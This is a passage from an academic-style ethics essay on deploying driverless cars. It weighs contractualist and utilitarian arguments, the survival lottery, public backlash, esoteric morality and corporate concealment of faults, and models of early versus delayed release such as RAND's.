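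Chappell agrees in *Savulescu's Epidemic* (2013). The epidemic strikes once and affects everybody, so there is no need to worry about frightening future patients away from hospitals. Readers also find it harder to picture themselves as the healthy person and the dying as somebody else, perhaps somebody partly to blame for being ill.

Readers of both posts suggested asking people in advance whether they wanted to join. Those who joined would accept the risk of Extraction in return for the chance of a cure, and doctors would leave the others alone. Chappell finds this more comfortable, but asks what policymakers should do if there is no time to ask. He thinks they should impose Extraction, because it would have been rational for everyone to agree to it. One of his readers still thought it wrong to kill people who would have voted against the policy. Another would refuse to kill one person to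 save five if there were only six people in the world, but would kill a billion to save five billion. Chappell was surprised, since he expected the wrongness of killing to grow in proportion to the number of people killed.

Savulescu concludes that if Extraction is permissible, so is every killing of one innocent person to save five, at least for consequentialists and contractualists. This conclusion is too broad, because people would choose Extraction without knowing who will recover, while the young man in Transplant knows he is healthy.

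The argument applies much better to driverless cars when everyone is equally exposed to traffic. Deployment improves each person's chances, as Extraction does, and it doesn't use anyone's body. Someone who accepts Extraction because it is in everybody's interest should find the cars easier to accept, although they reduce each person's risk by far less. But people can't opt out in the way Savulescu's readers wanted, because even those who refuse to ride in driverless cars still have to cross roads where the cars drive.

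### Complaints before and after the event

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object to a principle only for their own sake, and many people's small complaints cannot together outweigh one person's serious complaint. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann however many people had headaches, whereas a utilitarian would let her die if enough people had them. If contractualists can accept the cars, the case for deployment doesn't depend on adding up benefits as utilitarians do.

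Contractualists disagree about whether to assess complaints before or after the outcome is known. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends assessing them before. In its main example, as Rüger describes it, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves all of them but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of perfect health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Suppose perfect health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The expected value for each child is 8 with the paralysing vaccine and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 with the risky one. Anyone who cared only about Ann, one of the children, would give her the risky vaccine, and the same is true of every other child. If Ann died, the doctors could still say they had done what was best for her given the evidence they had.

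If we assess complaints after the event, the risky vaccine looks much worse. About 1,000 children will die, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, even though nobody knows yet which children they will be. Scanlon used to assess complaints this way, but he changed his mind, crediting Frick's work.

Rüger thinks the before-the-event view gives too much weight to ignorance. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot one of them dead or injure the other 25, leaving each at 9.5 on the same scale. A contractualist who can see that Zeta would die must save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who would die, each hostage has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he injures 25. The before-the-event view then favours the killing, although the only change is that nobody can see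 into the boxes.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, objects that the view is also callous towards victims. In one example, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of serious injury from falling debris. One of them, a farmer called Jeb, loses an arm. If $500,000 would make up for the injury, paying each person at risk 50 cents has the same expected value as promising to pay the injured in full. Someone who looks only at people's prospects beforehand can't explain why giving Jeb 50 cents and nothing more would be wrong.

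When everyone is equally exposed, the before-the-event view clearly permits the driverless cars, because each person's risk of death falls and nobody has a reason to object. After the event, the 100 people who died only because of the cars have a complaint, and they can't be compensated because they are dead. But without the cars, 500 other people would have an equally serious complaint. Endörfer discusses a similar case in which speeding ambulances run over one person, but two patients would die if ambulances had to obey the usual traffic rules. Each of the three has the same amount at stake, so one patient's complaint balances that of the person run over, and the second patient's breaks the tie in favour of speeding. The same reasoning favours deploying the cars, since 500 people would have a complaint against withholding them and only 100 against deploying them. Some contractualists reject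 this kind of tie-breaking, and it is unclear what they should conclude about the cars.

Both views therefore permit deployment, at least with a tie-breaker. But they would seem to permit the survival lottery too, since its figures are the same. A contractualist who wants to avoid this has to object to the kind of conduct the lottery involves. Endörfer allows for such objections. For example, he thinks it is wrong to aim a revolver with five bullets in its six chambers at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, even if the shooter pays full compensation for any injury. People could similarly reject a principle that lets officials treat their bodies as a supply of organs. It is harder to make this objection to a crash that the engineers were doing their best to prevent.

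### When passengers gain and pedestrians lose

So far the people at risk have also been the people who benefit. Suppose instead that there are eight million car users and two million pedestrians who never travel by car, and that the 500 people saved are all car users while the 100 newly killed are all from this group of pedestrians. Deployment raises each pedestrian's yearly risk by 5 in 100,000 and lowers each car user's by 6.25 in 100,000. A car user would lose more from a ban than a pedestrian loses from deployment, so the cars are still permissible on the before-the-event view, but only narrowly.

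The verdict changes if there are only one million pedestrians. Each one's risk then rises by 10 in 100,000, while each of the nine million car users gains about 5.6 in 100,000. The pedestrians now have the stronger individual complaint, and the before-the-event view forbids deployment. If x is the number of pedestrians in millions, the complaints are equal when

100/x = 500/(10 − x)

This makes x about 1.7. If there are fewer pedestrians than that, deployment is wrong on this view, although it still saves 500 people and kills 100.

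An act utilitarian who looks only at direct effects would approve of the cars in either case. So would an after-the-event contractualist who accepts tie-breaking, because 500 deaths still outnumber 100. The before-the-event view is the stricter kind of contractualism here because it considers how much risk each pedestrian bears, though philosophers usually regard it as the more permissive kind.

Most people walk on some days and ride on others, but someone who walks a lot and rarely rides could still be worse off overall. Endörfer suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over residential areas, especially those where people are too poor to fly. A city could similarly keep driverless cars off its busiest shopping streets, or refuse to approve them until they are no more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers. A utilitarian would support these limits if they prevented more deaths than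 they caused.

A company might also promise to offset the harm to pedestrians with a later change that protects them. In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) raises a difficulty for anyone who would judge the two changes separately. He argues against the view that some ways of harming people are wrong even when they produce a somewhat greater benefit of the same kind for others. Both moderate and absolutist deontologists hold this view.

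In Huemer's example, Mary finds two prisoners, A and B, whose captors are torturing them with electric currents. She can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. Each dial increases one prisoner's pain and reduces the other's by twice as much. In the table, negative numbers are harms and positive numbers are benefits.

| What Mary does | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the first dial | −1 | +2 |
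| Turns the second dial | +2 | −1 |
| Turns both dials | +1 | +1 |

On the view Huemer is attacking, it is wrong to turn the first dial, because this tortures A to help B, and wrong to turn the second, even if Mary has already turned the first. It seems to follow that she may not turn both, yet doing so would reduce the suffering of both prisoners. One reply is that they would consent to the combination. But Huemer points out that each might hold out for turning only the dial that helps him. Someone who would rather be punched than shot by a mugger does not thereby consent to the punch.

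Software updates could have the same structure. Suppose one update kills 100 more pedestrians and saves 200 passengers, while another kills 100 more passengers and saves 200 pedestrians. Together they save a net 100 people in each group, but a regulator who rejected any update that caused new deaths would reject both. Opponents of harming could reply that their ban covers only deaths used as a means, and Huemer leaves open which harms such a ban should cover. His paradox is a good reason to judge the two updates together if the company is certain to release both. It does not justify killing the young man for his organs, because no second operation would make him better off.

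### When human driving becomes wrong

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard think the risk to bystanders should also decide when people have to stop driving. In their 2017 paper "When human beings are like drunk robots", an appendix to Monash University's *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (2018), they argue that selling driverless vehicles is unethical until they are safer than human drivers, and that driving should be illegal once the vehicles pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but their right to risk other people's is much weaker. Sparrow and Howard therefore consider someone who insists on driving when a safer machine is available to be morally like a drunk driver.

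Bhargava and Berkey (2016) make the same comparison in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, arguing that a ban on making and selling new human-driven cars would be justified under certain plausible conditions, partly for the reasons people usually give for compulsory vaccination. Sparrow and Howard also expect the law to start with new cars, since owners keep their cars for about a decade and some will not want to give up driving.

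A system can reduce total deaths before it becomes safer for third parties. In the pedestrian example, driverless cars save a net 400 lives but are more dangerous to people on foot. If anyone is behaving like a drunk in that case, it is the passengers in the driverless cars rather than the human drivers, because the passengers make themselves safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

Whether a machine drives more safely than humans also depends on which drivers it is compared with. Sparrow and Howard note that a small minority of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, so a machine could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose there are ten million drivers and 1,000 deaths, and each fatal crash kills only the driver who caused it. If one million reckless drivers account for 600 of the deaths, they each have a risk of 60 in 100,000, while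 the other nine million have a risk of about 4.4 in 100,000. A machine that gave everyone a risk of 6 in 100,000 would save 400 lives but make nine out of ten drivers less safe.

Sparrow and Howard say that consequentialists would introduce this machine at once, while Kantians might wait until it was safer than most drivers, or even than the best. It seems unfair to ask careful people to die so that reckless ones can live. Harris's Y and Z had a similar worry, so they excluded people who had ruined their own health from the benefits of the lottery. But real reckless drivers also kill other people, so careful drivers would gain something from getting them off the road.

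Sparrow and Howard expect machines to progress quickly from beating the average driver to beating the best, and they also think governments should reason as utilitarians about public health. But a utilitarian need not put everyone in a driverless car. If only the million reckless drivers switched, their deaths would fall from 600 to 60 and total deaths would fall to 460, 140 fewer than if everyone switched. It might be difficult to identify these drivers and make them switch, but a government should consider it before telling everyone else to stop driving.

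### Other ways to save the same lives

Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that speed limiters would also prevent many deaths and that the public has not demanded them. They expect people to be keener on driverless cars because these free drivers from a chore, while limiters only restrict them. They may be right, but that doesn't show that driverless cars are the best way to save lives.

Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) responds to a remark by Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the driverless taxi company Waymo, that she thought society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot. The article argues for preventing both the deaths that machines cause and the deaths that people cause, rather than choosing between them. Cities could build bicycle lanes that no car can enter, governments could require speed limiters and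 emergency brakes, and people could rely less on cars.

Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, give some evidence that these measures work. Total road deaths in the United States peaked in 1972, and seat belts, better car design and laws against drunk driving contributed a lot to the later decline. Bailey and Erickson favour the Safe System approach, which treats human error as inevitable and calls for roads that make it less deadly. After Minnesota adopted it, road deaths there fell by 40 per cent over ten years. In an analysis of 53 countries, those using the approach had the lowest death rates and the fastest declines. Places that adopt it may also be more serious about safety in other ways, so the approach may not explain all of the difference. But street design can almost certainly save many lives.

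This is a serious objection for an act utilitarian, because redesigning streets is an alternative to deployment. Suppose redesigning the country's streets would reduce deaths from 1,000 to 550. That is better than the 600 deaths with deployment, and no driverless car would kill anyone.

The obvious reply is to do both. If the redesign cuts deaths by 45 per cent and the cars cut the remainder by 40 per cent, 330 people die. Bailey and Erickson note that a 2018 plan by the RAND Corporation and the National Safety Council to eliminate US road deaths by 2050 includes driverless cars alongside other measures. Most of the measures are compatible, and a carmaker's engineers would not be redesigning roads if they stopped working on driverless cars.

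But the reply fails if deployment is likely enough to prevent the redesign. A government might spend the same money on roads for driverless cars, or put off rebuilding its streets because it expects the cars to solve the problem. If the redesign would otherwise certainly go ahead, and q is the probability that deployment stops it, then

expected deaths with deployment = 330(1 − q) + 600q = 330 + 270q

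This is more than 550 if q is above about 81 per cent. A utilitarian has to count such losses, even though they are not part of R because they are not responses to the system's failures. Bailey and Erickson argue that talk of saving lives with driverless cars has largely silenced discussion of the alternatives. Their evidence is mostly statements by carmakers, officials and consultants, which show how people promote the technology but not how many street projects it has stopped.

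The reply can also fail because the two measures prevent some of the same deaths. Suppose that driverless cars prevent half of the deaths that remain after the redesign but cause 100 new deaths a year. If the redesign leaves 550 deaths, the cars prevent 275 of them, for a net saving of 175 lives. If it leaves 200, the cars save 100 people and kill 100, and if it leaves fewer, they kill more people than they save. But the redesign would probably also reduce the number of people the cars kill, because a barrier that protects cyclists from human drivers also protects them from driverless cars.

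## Whether mistaken public reactions count, and whether failures may be hidden

Suppose that in the invented country a driverless car kills a girl who runs out from behind a parked van. No driver could have stopped in time, but a video of the crash spreads, and most people come to believe the car failed to detect her. Millions of them feel uneasy whenever a driverless car passes. A fifth of the passengers go back to driving themselves for a year. Meanwhile, journalists investigating the crash discover that the company has been ignoring complaints about the cars' brakes.

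A utilitarian has reasons to count the public's reaction to the crash even though the public is wrong about it. The reasons differ for each part of the reaction, which includes people's unease, the extra deaths when they return to driving, and the evidence about the brakes.

### Unease about the machines

Classical utilitarianism counts every kind of unhappiness, and slight unease can add up to a lot when many people feel it. If each death costs 40 years of life, the cars' net saving of 400 lives amounts to 16,000 years of life, or about 14 hours for each of the country's ten million people. If a year of living alongside the cars were as bad for each person as losing 14 hours of life, the unease would cancel the benefit.

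The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, argued that counting such feelings leads to unacceptable results. He imagined a society in which most people can't bear the sight of a small racial minority that does no harm. If the majority's discomfort counts, and is unlikely to fade soon, a utilitarian may have to recommend removing the minority. Utilitarians can avoid this by ignoring any distress that comes only from views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. Williams thought the argument for this was strong, since a thorough utilitarian would discount such feelings in himself.

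The same principle applies to Williams's best-known example, in which a traveller named Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty Indians. Their captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Jim's guilt gives a utilitarian little reason to oppose the shooting. If shooting is otherwise the best option, the guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards, and even at full weight it is only one man's guilt against nineteen lives. A regulator who couldn't live with having approved a machine that kills people is in much the same position.

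Some people would accuse Jim and the regulator of self-indulgent squeamishness. Williams replied that Jim's feelings express his belief that shooting would be wrong, and calling the feelings unpleasant doesn't refute that belief. The same is true of some of the public's unease. A father who is angry about the girl's death may think that companies have no right to put these machines on streets where children play. His anger doesn't make that true, but if it is true, it is a reason against deployment whether or not he is angry.

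The economist John Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, defined well-being by people's preferences instead of their feelings. A person's manifest preferences are the ones they act on, including any that come from false beliefs or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. Harsanyi counted only true preferences, and excluded any that were antisocial, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

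Harsanyi's ban on antisocial preferences makes little difference to driverless cars, because a frightened parent is not malicious. His distinction between manifest and true preferences matters more. Most people who avoid the cars want to be safe, so if the cars are safer, their true preference is probably to use them. But someone who knew all the facts might still prefer a slightly higher risk while driving to a lower one as a passenger, and Harsanyi would have to count that preference.

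However, unease based on a false belief is just as unpleasant. A woman who lies awake after watching the video suffers no less if the car was not at fault. A utilitarian who cares about feelings would be odd to ignore this, but anyone who counts it can't dismiss the prejudiced majority's discomfort on principle either. They have to argue that removing the minority would do more harm, or that there are better ways to deal with the discomfort. With driverless cars, explaining what happened in the crash may well be better than withdrawing them.

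### Deaths on the roads

If a fifth of the passengers return to driving for a year, and the cars' effects shrink in proportion, then 100 people whom the cars would have saved die, and 20 whom the cars would have killed live. R is 80, and N falls from 400 to 320. The 100 deaths count in full even though they result from a mistake. Some of the dead, such as a cyclist hit by someone who believed the story about the girl, may never have believed it themselves.

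Williams's argument for ignoring irrational distress doesn't extend to these deaths, because it concerns only unpleasant feelings considered in themselves. He expected utilitarians to count what prejudiced people do to a minority. He also discussed the precedent effect, in which people copy an act that was best in its own circumstances and get bad results because their circumstances are different. These people have confused two cases, but Williams called the effect "perfectly real" and thought that utilitarians should count it. For example, one government may ban a badly designed system after a crash, and others may cite the ban when they prohibit a much safer one.

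Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion about people who are not utilitarians. He thought both act and rule utilitarians have to take these people's behaviour as given, whether it is guided by traditional morality or self-interest. A regulator can try to change passengers' minds, but until she succeeds she has to plan around the views they hold now.

Williams was nonetheless suspicious of utilitarians who appeal to remote effects. He noticed that they accept very doubtful predictions when these support the respectable answer, such as that a single lie will make the whole world less truthful. The same suspicion is reasonable when someone opposes a deployment because of the backlash it might cause. How many deaths a backlash would cause is an empirical question, and a story about how those deaths might happen is not enough to answer it.

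Judges face a version of this problem when a ruling would anger the public. *If People Would Be Outraged by their Rulings, Should Judges Care* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that in rare but important cases judges may consider outrage to avoid a futile or perverse outcome. A ruling that recognised a new right might be futile if officials ignored it, and perverse if it provoked an amendment that also abolished older rights. Sunstein acknowledges a rule-consequentialist argument for forbidding judges to consider outrage at all, because they may predict it badly and may become too timid.

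He thinks his analysis also has lessons for presidents, governors and mayors. Regulators are probably better than judges at predicting how people will respond to a safety decision, since this is part of their work. But too much caution may be a greater danger for them, because the people who die as a result rarely know that the regulator could have saved them.

*Well, Should They?*, a response to Sunstein, says that US Supreme Court justices almost certainly moderate some of their decisions to avoid provoking the public. It also describes the legal scholar Alexander Bickel's account of doctrines that let courts rule narrowly or not at all. A regulator can similarly approve the cars in one city before the rest of the country.

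### Whether giving way rewards outrage

If officials give way whenever the public is outraged, taxi companies and rival carmakers have a reason to provoke outrage. Suppose that a campaign based on a false story will cost 120 lives if the government stands firm, because passengers will stay away, and 80 if it calms them by suspending the cars for about ten weeks. Considering this campaign alone, the government should suspend the cars. But suppose that each suspension encourages another campaign with probability p, while standing firm once would discourage all future campaigns. Always giving way then has an expected cost of

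80 + 80p + 80p² + … = 80/(1 − p)

This is more than 120 if p is above one in three, and the government should then stand firm.

This argument is itself utilitarian, since it counts the future campaigns among the consequences. It works best against people who use outrage to get what they want. Frightened passengers are not bargaining, and refusing to suspend the cars won't make them less afraid. Most outcries probably involve both kinds of people, so officials need to find out who is mainly responsible for each one.

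Others object that an official who gives way to a false belief is endorsing it, but an official can act on a predicted reaction without agreeing with it. A ferry captain may stay in port because he expects his passengers to panic in a mild swell and all rush to one side of the boat, even if he thinks the swell is harmless and tells them so. Likewise, a regulator can suspend the cars to prevent a longer boycott and still say publicly that the car was not to blame for the girl's death.

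The sheriff in McCloskey's example could truthfully say that he too is only predicting a riot and doesn't share the mob's prejudice. Most people would still think it wrong of him to frame an innocent man. Not sharing the prejudice doesn't excuse the terrible thing he does to the victim. A regulator who suspends the cars doesn't frame anyone, although some people will die because human drivers have replaced the cars.

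### What an outcry can reveal

Officials often don't know whether a reaction is mistaken until they have investigated, and the reaction may help them find out. Sunstein thinks judges can have epistemic as well as practical reasons to pay attention to outrage, since widespread disagreement with a ruling may be a sign that it is wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how people formed their opinions. If 40 passengers in different cities independently complain that their cars brake too late, that is good evidence of a fault. But anger among four million people who have seen the same video adds little to the evidence in the video.

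Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the cars have a serious fault. If they do, there is a 60 per cent chance of a wave of independent complaints, and if they don't, a 15 per cent chance. When the complaints arrive, the probability of a fault rises to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 0.31

The complaints are still more likely to be wrong than right, but the regulator now has an excellent reason to inspect the cars.

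In the case of the girl, people were wrong about the crash, but their reaction led journalists to a real problem with the brakes. The reaction also showed that the company did not take complaints seriously, which makes its other safety claims less credible. A regulator should use this information to revise her estimates of S and K. Any deaths that result from passengers going back to driving themselves belong in R.

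### Esoteric morality

If the public's reaction to a failure would cause deaths, a company could apparently prevent them by keeping the failure secret. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick held that secrecy could sometimes make an act right on utilitarian principles. Some exceptions to moral rules do good only if few people make them, just as one traveller can safely cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. Many other exceptions don't need secrecy. If it is right for one person to lie about how he voted in a secret ballot, it is right for every voter, and everybody can know this.

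Sometimes people can discuss even these exceptions openly. Sidgwick's example was celibacy, which would be a disaster if everyone chose it. People can agree that it is permissible because most will want to marry anyway. But people's reluctance to lie depends on their belief that lying is wrong. If they all agreed that lying was fine as long as few people did it, the reluctance would disappear. Someone who wants to make an exception of this kind therefore has to hide it.

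Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. He used the term "esoteric morality" for a morality that differs from the one taught publicly, and thought the case for it should itself be kept from the public. He admitted this was paradoxical. He also gave utilitarian reasons for the ordinary view that secrecy doesn't make a bad act right. People can't disapprove of acts they don't know about, so a general tolerance of secrecy would protect wrongdoers, and concealing acts makes a person less truthful. He thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that a secret exception would do no harm on the whole.

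De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). In one of their examples, which also appears in the Polish version, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), a soldier with two small children has deserted, and the law requires life imprisonment. Only one or two people know, and the general can trust them. If everyone learned that fathers of small children could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well. The general secretly lets the soldier off and has his officers destroy the records. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think this may be the right decision even though announcing it would be wrong.

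They take the same view of a surgeon who could kill one patient to save four in perfect secrecy, though they don't think real surgeons can be certain of secrecy. They say it is probably better to advise doctors, even in private, never to consider killing a patient who wants to live, because telling them about the exception would encourage professional arrogance.

John Rawls held that moral principles must meet a publicity condition. Hooker, in *Publicity in morality* (2010), explains that such principles must be suitable for people to acknowledge widely, teach to children and use to justify their behaviour to one another. Rawls traced the idea to Kant, and Hooker requires the rules in his own rule-consequentialism to meet the condition. Williams criticised Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism" because it seemed suited to colonial administrators who thought they knew better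 than the people they governed.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that philosophers who make publicity part of the definition of morality narrow the most important practical question, which is what a person ought to do. This seems right, since we can't settle by definition whether the general should have spared the soldier. But utilitarians have their own reason to care about publicity. Harsanyi judges a moral rule by how well it would work if everyone knew about it, since in principle anyone could work out which rules are best. If everyone knew that companies hid fatal faults whenever disclosure would lead to more deaths, nobody would find a company's silence reassuring.

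The publicity condition applies to principles and does not require people to reveal every fact. The public could accept a rule that keeps medical records private, or one that lets a company withhold the details of a security flaw for a few weeks while repairing it. The public seems much less likely to accept a rule that lets a company decide which fatal faults to disclose.

People who openly defend secrecy also become harder to believe. Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie* describes a debate in which Singer recommended giving about 10 per cent of one's income to charity, far less than he had once demanded. The blog's author had read Singer's defence of esoteric morality and decided that Singer was almost certainly feigning moderation. A reader of the post thought that Singer had merely changed his emphasis. Singer could hardly settle the matter by insisting that he was sincere, and a company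 with a known policy of hiding faults would have the same difficulty.

### A company with a report to hide

Suppose the company's engineers discover that its cars sometimes fail to detect pedestrians at dusk. This fault accounts for 50 of the 100 people newly killed each year. The engineers can repair it, after which the cars will save a net 450 lives a year. The executives can either publish the engineers' report or suppress it and have the fault repaired quietly.

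If they publish, there is a probability b that the government bans the cars for two years, at a cost of 900 lives. If they suppress the report, there is a probability p that somebody exposes them. The government then bans the cars for four years because it no longer trusts the company, which costs 1,800 lives. Suppression also keeps the report from other companies whose cars have the same fault, and those cars kill 45 more people before their makers discover it. Suppressing the report is expected to cost fewer lives than publishing it if

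1,800p + 45 < 900b

An act utilitarian who accepts these figures has to agree that, if b is 25 per cent, the executives should suppress the report as long as the risk of exposure is below 10 per cent. If b is 10 per cent, the risk has to be below 2.5 per cent. If b is 5 per cent or less, suppression cannot do better than publication, even if nobody finds out.

The company will struggle to keep the risk that low. If 40 employees know about the report, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it each year, the chance that it comes out within five years is about 18 per cent. Crash investigators and bereaved families' lawyers may also find it. Concealment can become a scandal in itself, as it did for the driverless taxi company Cruise after a crash in 2023.

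The calculation also assumes that a quiet repair is as good as a public one. Without outside engineers to check it, the repair may be incomplete. If the remaining fault kills 20 people a year for five years, suppression causes another 100 deaths, and with b at 25 per cent the highest acceptable risk of exposure falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. If exposure also makes people distrust honest companies, and so causes twice as many deaths, the limit falls to about 2 per cent. Suppression is therefore right only if a ban is fairly likely, exposure is very unlikely, the repair works, and few other people need the information.

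The executives are badly placed to judge any of this. They would lose sales, and perhaps their jobs, if they published the fault, even if no one died as a result, so they have a motive to exaggerate the risk of a ban and underestimate the risk of exposure. Yudkowsky warned about this kind of bias. They also can't ask independent experts to check their estimates without revealing the fault, so the secrecy they are trying to justify prevents anyone else from correcting them.

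*What's wrong with esoteric morality* (Cholbi) calls a theory esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it when deciding what to do. Act utilitarianism may be esoteric for the executives. If they would usually misjudge when hiding a fault saves lives, they will save more lives by following a rule to publish every fatal fault.

The executives may even be wrong to assume that a ban would be a mistake. A company that has missed a fatal fault for years may well have missed others, and if the cars are much more dangerous than its figures suggest, a two-year ban could save lives. The government needs the report to find out, so suppressing it would prevent a ban whether or not it was justified.

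An act utilitarian also has to consider other ways of publishing the report. The company could show it to the regulator at once, then publish it with the repair, the results of independent tests and the record of lives saved. If this reduced the chance of a ban from 25 per cent to 5 per cent, the expected loss from publication would be 45 lives, which is no more than the expected loss from suppression even with perfect secrecy.

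## Models of deploying early against waiting

In the invented country, driverless cars save a net 400 lives a year from the day they arrive. Real systems improve with time and use, so a government also has to decide when to allow them. Early versions will crash more often than later ones, but if the government waits, people will die in crashes that even the early versions would have prevented. Researchers have built several models of this choice, but most leave out the public's reaction, which can reverse the answer.

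### The RAND model

The best-known model, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, estimates how many people die each year with and without driverless cars. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model makes no predictions by itself and relies on assumptions the user enters. These include how much Americans will drive, how quickly ordinary cars will become safer, when driverless cars will arrive and how widely they will spread. The user also enters how much extra travel driverless cars encourage, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade the ones already on the road.

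Kalra and Groves used 500 scenarios to compare releasing autonomous vehicles when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. According to the main results, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017), the 10 per cent policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, and in the long term under all of them, often by more than half a million.

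RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars account for 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars learn mainly by driving, so the early cars improve quickly once many people own them. In their model, the early cars are about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the late cars go on sale.

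Waiting is likely to lose in this model because the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day and nobody reacts to their crashes, so every mile they take over saves lives. Cars that are 10 per cent safer would increase total deaths only if they led people to travel over 11 per cent further. Without that much extra travel, waiting can catch up only if it leads to much better or more popular cars. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that the cars could improve quickly without widespread use.

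During the research, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and he had previously worked on Google's driverless car. RAND states that neither he nor these companies influenced the report.

The technology writer Brad Templeton takes the argument further in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, written after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. He imagines a car that kills someone every million miles, 80 times the human rate, and so kills 100 people in its first 100 million miles. But once mature versions drive a trillion miles a year, they kill 2,000 people a year where human drivers would have killed 12,500. Each year of delay in reaching that point means 10,500 more deaths, so the first 100 deaths would be worthwhile if the early driving brought that point forward by four days.

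The same arithmetic is an argument against recklessness if the 100 deaths delay deployment. Templeton accepts this, saying that a pure utilitarian would favour whatever speeds up deployment "as long as bad PR from incidents does not slow progress more". He also assumes that releasing the cars a year later delays their eventual spread by a full year. But in RAND's two scenarios, releasing the cars 20 years later delays their reaching 80 per cent of miles driven by only 10 years, because people adopt the better cars faster.

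### How the assumptions have fared

Driverless cars have spread more slowly than in RAND's early scenario. In 2020 consumers could not buy one, and Waymo was still expanding its driverless service around Phoenix, Arizona, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). By early 2026 Waymo had opened its taxis to the public in 10 US cities, according to Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. Armaan Malhotra, Avery Nathens and their colleagues have since forecast the effect on injuries, assuming that driverless vehicles account for between 1 and 10 per cent of US miles by 2035. Even from 10 per cent, the share would have to rise to 80 per cent in 25 years to match RAND's early scenario for 2060.

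The cars' safety seems to have improved faster than RAND assumed. Malhotra told Howe, in *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*, that Waymo's data show 80 per cent fewer injuries than with human drivers. The data come mostly from big cities, so the figure may not hold for country roads, or for deaths. But if it is roughly right, Waymo passed the 75 per cent mark while driving a tiny share of the country's miles, progress of a kind that Kalra and Groves thought implausible. Waiting for 75 per cent might then have caused fewer extra deaths than they expected. But Waymo got there by carrying passengers in a few places and then expanding, rather than by keeping its cars off the road, and neither of RAND's published scenarios describes that approach.

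Malhotra's forecast also shows that the benefits may be hard to notice. Byford reports in *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries* that the cars would prevent between 67,000 and just over a million injuries in a decade. In every scenario, the total number of injuries with the cars is still within the range of uncertainty for the total without them.

### Adding a backlash

Kalra acknowledged that her model leaves out public backlash. She told RAND that a backlash against a crash, even one caused by a relatively safe car, could "grind the industry to a halt" and might lead to the greatest loss of life over time. So she thought the best policy was probably somewhere between releasing cars that are just better than average and waiting until they are nearly perfect. She did not say how likely a backlash would have to be to justify waiting, but the two published scenarios are enough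 to calculate it.

Suppose that early release leads to a backlash with probability b, and that the backlash ends the technology for good before it has saved anyone. Late release carries no such risk. In thousands of lives, early release is better if

1,100(1 − b) > 580

or b < 1 − 580/1,100, which is about 47 per cent.

This limit depends on the scenarios. If late release saved a million lives, early release would be better only if b were below 9 per cent. The limit also depends on ending the count in 2070. If both policies went on to save 30,000 lives a year until 2100, early release would save 2 million and late release 1.48 million, and the limit would fall to 26 per cent. It would fall because, over a longer period, a head start matters less and losing the technology for good matters more.

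Nearly perfect cars could provoke a backlash too. If w is the probability that late release ends the technology, early release is better if

1,100(1 − b) > 580(1 − w)

If w is 10 per cent, the limit on b rises to about 53 per cent, and if w is 20 per cent, it rises to about 58 per cent. If the two risks are equal, early release is always better. The argument for waiting therefore depends on how much waiting for safer cars would reduce the risk of a backlash.

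One way to estimate this is to suppose that each death in the cars' first year has the same small, independent chance c of ending the technology. If the cars replace driving that would have killed 100 people, cars that are 10 per cent safer kill 90 and cars that are 90 per cent safer kill 10. Early release is then better if

1,100(1 − c)⁹⁰ > 580(1 − c)¹⁰

This is true if c is below about 0.8 per cent. If the first year's fleet were ten times as large, c would have to be below about 0.08 per cent. A big launch is therefore much riskier for the technology than a small one, even if the cars are the same.

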